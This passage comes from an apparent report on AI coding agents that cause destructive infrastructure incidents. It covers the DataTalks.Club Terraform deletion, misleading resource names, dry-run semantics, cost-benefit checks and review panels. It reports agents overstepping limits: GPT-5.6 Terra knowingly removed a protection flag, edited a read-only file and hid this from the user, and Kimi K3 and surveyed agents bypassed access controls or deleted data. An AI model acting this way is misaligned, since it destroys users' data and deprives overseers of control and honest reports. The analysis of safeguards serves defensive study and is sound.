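The read-only files are more informative about how agents interpret settings. A file may be read-only because someone wants to protect it or because a permission is wrong, and an agent can't tell which from the error message. Lim and Neo repeated these audits with a written rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions, which removed this ambiguity. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then no longer bypassed the protection in any audit, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100.

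An agent may understand a setting and still override it. In one audit without the written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra found that a flag on the file prevented all changes. According to the researchers, it recognized the flag as deliberate protection. It then removed the flag, edited the file and never told the user. A clearer name for the flag would probably have made no difference.

### What the survey of failures counted

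The continuation audits used simulated tools, so no real files were at risk. The May 2026 survey by Al Hasan and Biswas covers failures that users reported. The researchers found 547 incidents among 16,586 public issue reports and rated 326 of the incidents high or critical in severity. Destructive operations occurred in 134 incidents, and access controls were bypassed in 100. Data loss resulted from 170 incidents.

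More than 65% of the incidents happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. This may partly reflect how often people give agents such work. The survey contains only failures, so it can't be used to calculate how often either kind of task goes wrong.

It has no category for misleading names. The closest causes are "agentic hallucination" (136 incidents), which includes false beliefs about the state of a system, and "contextual retrieval failure" (105 incidents), in which an agent loses track of that state. An incident can have several causes, so these counts overlap.

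In one incident, an agent relied on a project description that was eight days old, concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. The agent later wrote that it would have broken the production system and "would have done it confidently". An outdated name might mislead an agent in the same way. Reading the current code would have corrected the agent's mistake.

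A name may also have contributed to an expensive mistake on Microsoft's Azure. An agent setting up a development system chose a `GeneralPurpose` database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data. The developer noticed six months later, after a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30. Al Hasan and Biswas don't say whether the name influenced the choice, though "general purpose" sounds like a sensible default. They blame the agent for not checking the size of the data or the prices, and either check would have exposed the problem whatever the option was called.

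### A test that changes only the names

No published benchmark appears to change only the names of resources or settings on a working system. *SIR-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that investigate security incidents, runs simulated attacks in real cloud accounts and varies the resource names. But it also varies regions, timing and attack techniques, because the purpose is to turn 129 original cases into 794, not to mislead the agent.

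Studies of tool use have come closer to testing the effect of misleading names. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replaces tool names, descriptions and argument names in separate conditions. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares readable names with anonymous ones, such as `tool_00`, and with readable names shuffled among the tools. The same three-way comparison would work for configuration names in infrastructure.

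Researchers could build one small system and make three copies that differ only in their names. The table uses one example of each kind of misleading name.

| What the thing does | Honest name | Neutral name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives access to staging and production | `deploy-all` | `token-3` | `staging-deploy` |
| Blocks deletion in the web console only | `console_delete_guard` | `option_4` | `delete_protection` |
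| Holds the orders that customers are placing now | `orders-live` | `db-2` | `orders-old` |
| Tests a configuration file, then loads it | `check-and-load` | `tool-5` | `check-config` |

Each copy would hold the same data, permissions and documentation, and the names would have to change everywhere they appear, including in logs and connection settings. Otherwise the system might stop working, or the agent might notice two names for one database. The instruction would avoid the names and could, for example, ask the agent to reduce costs by deleting any database that no application uses.

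The agent would also need a way to find out the truth. In the copy with false names, it could list the open connections and see that `orders-old` is in use. Deleting it without checking would then be an avoidable mistake rather than bad luck.

A program could score the results as UnderspecBench does, by comparing the system before and after the agent's work. It should also record whether the agent ran a command that revealed the truth, and whether it did so before acting. Suppose agents delete the live database in 2% of runs with accurate names, 5% with neutral names and 15% with false ones. The 3-point difference between accurate and neutral names would measure the effect of lacking a helpful name, and the 10-point difference between neutral and false names would measure the additional harm from a false one.

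The experiment would need far more than InfraBench's three attempts per task. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 15% takes about 140 runs per version, and distinguishing 8% from 12% takes about 880. The runs should cover many different systems, since repeating one scenario hundreds of times would mostly measure how agents handle that scenario.

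A single false name could also skew the results by being unusually convincing or absurd. When Anbiaee and colleagues gave tools names unrelated to their function, they repeated the test with five such names in each condition to see whether the choice of word affected the result. An infrastructure test should do the same, and should place each false name among accurate ones, because a system where every name is wrong would look like a trap. Starting from a real work session, as Lim and Neo did, might make the test less obvious.

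Some tasks should involve a database that really is unused. Otherwise, an agent that never deleted anything would get a perfect score, and a company couldn't tell whether the agent could do the job.

Finally, researchers could run all three versions twice, once with a broad token and once with a token that can't delete the live database. If false names caused many attempted deletions in both cases but lasting damage only with the broad token, a company would know that better names reduce the number of mistakes, while narrower permissions limit the damage from them. Researchers can't separate these effects as cleanly using the incidents, because each happened only once, with one set of names and permissions.

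## DataTalks.Club, 2026: what a dry run or a look at the documentation can catch

In February 2026, two months before the PocketOS deletion, Claude Code destroyed an online school's live system with one Terraform command. Terraform has a dry run, which is meant to report what a command would do without doing it. It would have listed the production database among the things to be deleted, but nobody seems to have read such a list first. Other tools also offer a "dry run", but some of them would have revealed much less.

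### A new laptop and an old state file

DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data and machine learning. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On February 26, the club's founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the agent advised him to keep that site separate from the course platform. He put both in one Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

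Grigorev had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. The deletion came about an hour after he started work:

1. The agent ran Terraform, which had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building all of it again. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled expecting five or six new resources and seeing about a hundred. The agent was working without permission prompts, so it had created some duplicates before he stopped it.
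2. He told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
4. The agent unpacked the archive into the folder it was working in, and the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
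5. Some duplicates were hard to delete, so the agent proposed running `terraform destroy`. Grigorev saw this and let it go ahead.

The command deleted the course platform's database, private network, load balancers and servers. Grigorev stayed calm at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 AM. Then he found that the snapshots were gone too. AWS's event log showed that the latest snapshot had existed, but he couldn't open it.

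He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support staff found a snapshot that his account didn't show. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. As at PocketOS, the data survived in a copy the customer couldn't see and had no reason to count on.

### What the plan would have listed

HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains how Terraform compares the configuration files, the state file and the real resources. Terraform gets the current condition of each resource in the state file from the cloud provider, compares it with the configuration, and lists the changes that would make them match. It doesn't search the account for resources missing from the state file. Because the state file was empty, Terraform treated the course platform as if it did not exist.

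`terraform destroy` uses the same records for a different purpose. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* compares it to removing every resource from the configuration and then applying the change. So its effect depended on which state file was in the folder:

| State file in the folder | What an ordinary plan would propose | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
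| None | Build everything, about 100 resources | Nothing |
| The new one, listing the duplicates | Build whatever is still missing | The duplicates |
| The old one, listing production | Add the few resources for the new site | The course platform |

The agent could have found this out by running `terraform plan -destroy`. According to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, this shows the proposed deletions without carrying them out. A sample in *terraform destroy*, a tutorial by the vendor Firefly, begins "Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 35 to destroy" and includes the address of a database. Terraform normally shows the list and asks the user to type "yes" before it deletes anything. Grigorev's timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", an option that skips this question, so Terraform would have started deleting before anyone could read the list.

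A quick glance at the plan might not have been enough. Production and the duplicates were created from the same configuration, so Terraform's labels for them would have been the same. They differed in the identifiers that AWS assigns, such as the network's ID. The agent had already worked out which resources were duplicates, and comparing their IDs with those in the plan would have exposed the error. If the old file had simply replaced the new one, as Grigorev describes, it couldn't have listed the duplicates, so the plan would have contained everything the agent was supposed to protect and none of the duplicates it was supposed to delete.

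The loss of the snapshots would have been easier to miss. AWS makes them automatically, so the state file has no separate entry for them. The only sign in the plan would probably have been the line `delete_automated_backups = true`, which is clearly named but listed among the database's many other settings, where a reader might not get to it.

### How far the name was at fault

The name `terraform destroy` warns that the command is destructive, but neither it nor the name of the state file indicates what will be destroyed. HashiCorp's *State* explains that Terraform names this file `terraform.tfstate` by default, whatever infrastructure it describes. When the agent unpacked the archive, a state file listing production infrastructure replaced one with the same name that listed duplicates. A more specific name, such as `course-platform.tfstate`, would have helped mainly because Terraform wouldn't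 have loaded that file automatically.

It isn't clear that the agent relied on the file's name. According to Grigorev's postmortem, the agent reasoned that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". In the later interview, he remembered it calling one-by-one deletion boring. Either way, the agent was wrong about what the state file covered. If the file had still listed only the duplicates, the command would have done what Grigorev wanted, so this false belief explains why production was lost. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so it had less excuse for the mistake than a newcomer who found the file already there.

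Grigorev approved the command because he shared the belief. He blames himself, not Claude, although he told Rootly that he wouldn't have unpacked the production state and then run `destroy` if working by hand. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the incident to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". That mistake explains the duplicates, but it would not have affected production on its own. The loss also required the return of the old file, credentials that could delete production, and backups that disappeared with the database.

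### Five meanings of "dry run"

An agent that has learned to run Terraform's plan first might expect the same protection from any option called `dry-run`. The documentation shows otherwise:

| Tool | What its dry run does | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AWS EC2, `DryRun` | Checks whether the caller has permission | What the request would delete |
| Kubernetes, `--dry-run=client` | Prints the object it would send, without sending it | Whether the cluster would accept the request |
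| Kubernetes, `--dry-run=server` | Has the cluster process the request but save nothing | Later effects, such as the deletion of dependent objects |
| Ansible, check mode | Simulates the tasks that support it and skips others | What the skipped tasks would do |
| Terraform, `plan` | Lists changes to the resources it manages | Effects on anything outside its records |

EC2 is Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, and its dry run is the easiest to misread. According to AWS's *TerminateInstances*, a dry run returns the code `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission to delete the server. AWS classes this as an error response, although it means that the real request would be allowed. The response doesn't mention the server's disks, even though deleting a server also deletes, by default, any disk attached at launch. An agent with excessive permissions will get the same response for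 every server in the account, including the ones it should leave alone.

The meaning of "dry run" can change even within one company. According to AWS's *dryRun*, a dry run in Amazon's Network Firewall service also checks whether the request is valid and returns the result the real request would.

Kubernetes' *kubectl delete* page describes client and server versions of the dry-run option. The server version is much more thorough, because the cluster fills in default values and runs its usual validation. The design proposal, *KEP-576* (2018), calls for a response as close as possible to a real one. But when an object is deleted, Kubernetes normally deletes its dependents afterwards, in the background. A dry run doesn't delete the object, so it doesn't trigger those later deletions, and the response covers only the object that the agent named.

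The server version also relies on a kind of label. Clusters can run add-on programs called admission controllers, which inspect or alter each request and may also cause side effects, such as writing to another system. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the cluster processes a dry run only if every controller has declared that it will cause no side effects. If a declaration is wrong, the dry run can change something.

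Ansible configures machines by working through a written list of tasks. Its dry run, called check mode, skips most tasks that run shell commands because their effects can't be predicted. Suppose one task runs a command to find old log folders and the next task deletes them. Check mode skips the search, so it may report that there is nothing to delete even if a real run would delete 40 folders. Whoever writes a task can also set it to run for real in check mode.

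Even a Terraform plan can have side effects. While planning, Terraform reads information from "data sources", and one type runs a program that the user supplies. According to an old copy of the documentation, HashiCorp expects such a program to have "no observable side-effects", but that depends on the program's author. In *Terraform data external resource bash script executing while run terraform plan*, one user asked how to stop a script from running during planning. If such a script creates a new password each time it runs, every plan will create a new password.

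HashiCorp's *Security model* warns that a plan can execute arbitrary code, and that permission to plan is equivalent to permission to write for security purposes. Restricting an agent to planning protects a company against an accidental `destroy`, but it doesn't make the agent read-only.

A plan can also be out of date by the time someone acts on it. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later apply exactly those changes. `terraform destroy` doesn't accept a saved plan, so a careful agent would save the plan from `terraform plan -destroy` and pass that file to `terraform apply`. It should also avoid `-refresh=false`, which speeds up planning by not checking the real resources and can make the plan wrong.

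### A checking procedure

No single check catches every problem, so an agent should combine several. In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to delete `reports-test`, an old EC2 server that nobody uses.

1. Resolve the name to a unique identifier. Two EC2 servers can have the same name, so the agent lists every server called `reports-test`. It finds one and notes its ID and account number. From then on it uses the ID.
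2. Read the documentation for the installed version. The agent learns that deleting a server is permanent and can delete attached disks as well.
3. Query the live state. The server has had no traffic for 30 days. It has two disks, an 8-gigabyte system disk and a 500-gigabyte disk of finance reports. EC2 will delete both with the server, and the second has no backup.
4. Run the dry run. It returns `DryRunOperation`, so the agent has permission.
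5. Compare the listed effects with the intended ones. The engineer wanted to delete an unused test server. The request would also delete 500 gigabytes of finance reports.
6. Stop if they differ. The agent tells the engineer about the second disk and waits for an answer.

The name was misleading because someone had used a test server to store real data. The agent discovered this by looking at the disks, and would have done so even if it had believed the word "test". The dry run showed almost none of the effects, so the agent had to list them itself from the documentation and the live state. With Terraform, the plan would have shown more of them.

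Documentation can be wrong, as the mismatched tool descriptions showed, which is one reason to query the live state too. But live data also has gaps. If an accounting program reads the reports once a quarter, 30 days without traffic doesn't prove that the server is unused. The agent could suggest stopping the server instead of deleting it, since a stopped server keeps its disks. If the accounting program then fails, someone can start the server again.

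The first step also helps when setting permissions. AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2* describes a rule that lets users delete any server except those tagged `environment=production`. If nobody tagged a production server when it went live, the rule lets users delete it, and an agent that can edit tags can remove the protection from other servers. A rule that lists server IDs, or a separate account for production, doesn't depend on tags in this way.

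### When a check is worth its cost

An agent that ran all six steps before every command would be slow and expensive. A simple rule is that a check pays for itself when

d × p × L > c

where d is the share of errors that the check catches, p is the chance that the action is an error, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose one deletion in 100 is a mistake (p = 0.01), a mistake costs $20,000, and the procedure catches nine mistakes in ten (d = 0.9). The procedure then saves an average of 0.9 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $180 per deletion. If the extra commands and waiting cost $5 (c = $5), the agent should check. For restarting a test service, where a mistake might cost $50, the same check would save only 45 cents. With these values of d, p and c, the check breaks even when a mistake costs about $556.

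The same rule applies to adding a second check. After the first check, one deletion in 1,000 is still an undetected mistake. If a human review costs $40 and catches half of those mistakes, it saves an average of 0.5 × 0.001 × $20,000 = $10 per deletion, which is less than it costs. The review would be well worth adding if the loss were $500,000, because it would then save $250 per deletion.

The value of d depends on the type of error. EC2's dry run is very good at detecting missing permissions, but d is zero when an agent has permission to delete the wrong server. Running it takes almost no effort, yet it could still do harm if someone skipped a better check because of a positive result.

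The cost, c, should include false alarms. If the procedure wrongly stops 5% of harmless deletions and each stop takes $40 of an engineer's time, that adds about $2 to c. Nobody knows p accurately. A small company should also be more cautious than the formula implies about a loss that would put it out of business. The formula is most useful for ranking actions, because L probably varies far more than p between restarting a test service and deleting a database. Making deletions reversible lowers L, which can make some checks unnecessary.

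### Approval fatigue

The most familiar check is asking a person, but one objection is that people who see many requests stop reading them. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and two other Google engineers warn that reviewing every line of much more code leads to fatigue and "rubber-stamping". An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

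These are informed opinions, not measurements. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts doesn't settle the question either, because careful users would also approve most requests if most requests were fine. To settle it, researchers would need to mix harmful commands with harmless ones and count how many people caught the harmful ones.

Still, people very likely pay less attention as the number of requests grows. An agent that makes 200 requests a day, at 30 seconds each, takes up an hour and 40 minutes of someone's time. If it asks only about the four actions that nobody could undo, it takes two minutes, and the person is more likely to read the details. In terms of the rule, unnecessary requests increase the total time spent checking and probably also lower d for the requests that matter.

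Grigorev doesn't seem to have been tired of prompts, since he had turned them off. He noticed the `destroy` command and thought about it, but he didn't know that the state file had changed. He would probably have approved a prompt that showed only `terraform destroy`, but he might have refused one that listed the course platform's database.

### Delay in emergencies

Checking costs more during an outage because the system stays down while the check runs. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute, waiting ten minutes for a human reviewer costs $10,000, while a four-second automated check costs about $67. Google's system for adding background information to alerts is allowed only about two minutes, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider any delay in fixing an incident costly.

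This is a better reason to automate checks than to skip them. People under pressure make more mistakes, so p is probably higher in an emergency. A wrong deletion could also turn a short outage into permanent data loss. An agent could restart a service immediately and still wait for approval before deleting anything. Teams can also do some of the checking in advance, for example by keeping a verified list of production IDs.

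### Reviewers who believe the same name

A second reviewer is much less useful if the name that misled the agent also misleads the reviewer. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) give the example of an agent that must free disk space and finds a folder called `/backups/active/`. The agent takes "active" to mean backups still being made, and deletes the only copies that could restore the database. Another model reading the same path could easily make the same mistake.

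If two reviewers each approve 18.5% of unsafe actions and make their mistakes independently, both approve an unsafe action only 3.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 18.5%, and the second reviewer adds cost without catching anything the first missed. He and Yu recommend assuming that reviewers built on the same family of models make highly correlated errors unless there is evidence that they don't.

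The test used a panel of reviewers that differed in both model and role, such as security auditor or database administrator. Some roles could veto an action. Across 500 scenarios involving Kubernetes, databases and access permissions, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The median delay was 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk.

That is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to misleading names. The safety results exclude ambiguous scenarios, and a false name can make a dangerous action look clearly safe. If every reviewer on a panel saw only the name `reports-test`, they might all approve deleting the resource, whatever their models and roles. A single reviewer that looked up the attached disks would do better. The panel's members could read some live data, so part of the improvement may have come from better evidence rather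 than different models.

Google separates the agent that writes code from the agent that tests or reviews it, so that the reviewer doesn't take over the author's assumptions. That should help when the error is in the author's reasoning, but if it is in a name that both agents read, the reviewer also needs information from another source. Human reviewers have the same problem. Grigorev, in effect the second reviewer of `terraform destroy`, had the same wrong idea of the state file as the agent.

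### What Google requires of agents

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the rules that Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its live systems running, apply to agents. One rule is that every system agents operate must have a dry run that shows an action's outcome and how far its effects would spread. EC2's permission check would not meet this requirement.

Agents must have their own identities, separate from those of their developers, and only the permissions they need, when they need them. They also need rate limits, automatic cut-offs and a way for people to interrupt them. Google's engineers want the underlying tools to be unable to take down production on their own, whoever calls them, rather than relying on the agent to be careful.

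To change something, an agent sends a request to a separate control system, which does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for other changes in progress. The system also takes current conditions into account, because taking a group of machines out of service may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at peak load. If the risk looks high, the system sends the request to a human engineer, even if the agent normally acts alone. Engineers can also stop all agents at once. Google's incident agent currently fixes minor incidents by itself and needs approval for critical operations.

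The paper reports that incidents are resolved faster with AI assistance, but not how many harmful actions these checks have stopped. Some of the checks would also miss a misleading name. An action can relate to a real incident and still target the wrong database, and a dry run shows the effects on whatever target the agent has chosen.

Few small teams could build such a control system. After the deletion, Grigorev moved the state file to shared storage and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews each plan and runs it himself. He turned on deletion protection in AWS and Terraform's `prevent_destroy`, and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to confirm that the backup works.

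He told Rootly that a larger team should use separate AWS accounts for development and production, so that an agent working on one can't reach the other. He considered that too much work for a one-person project and kept a single account.
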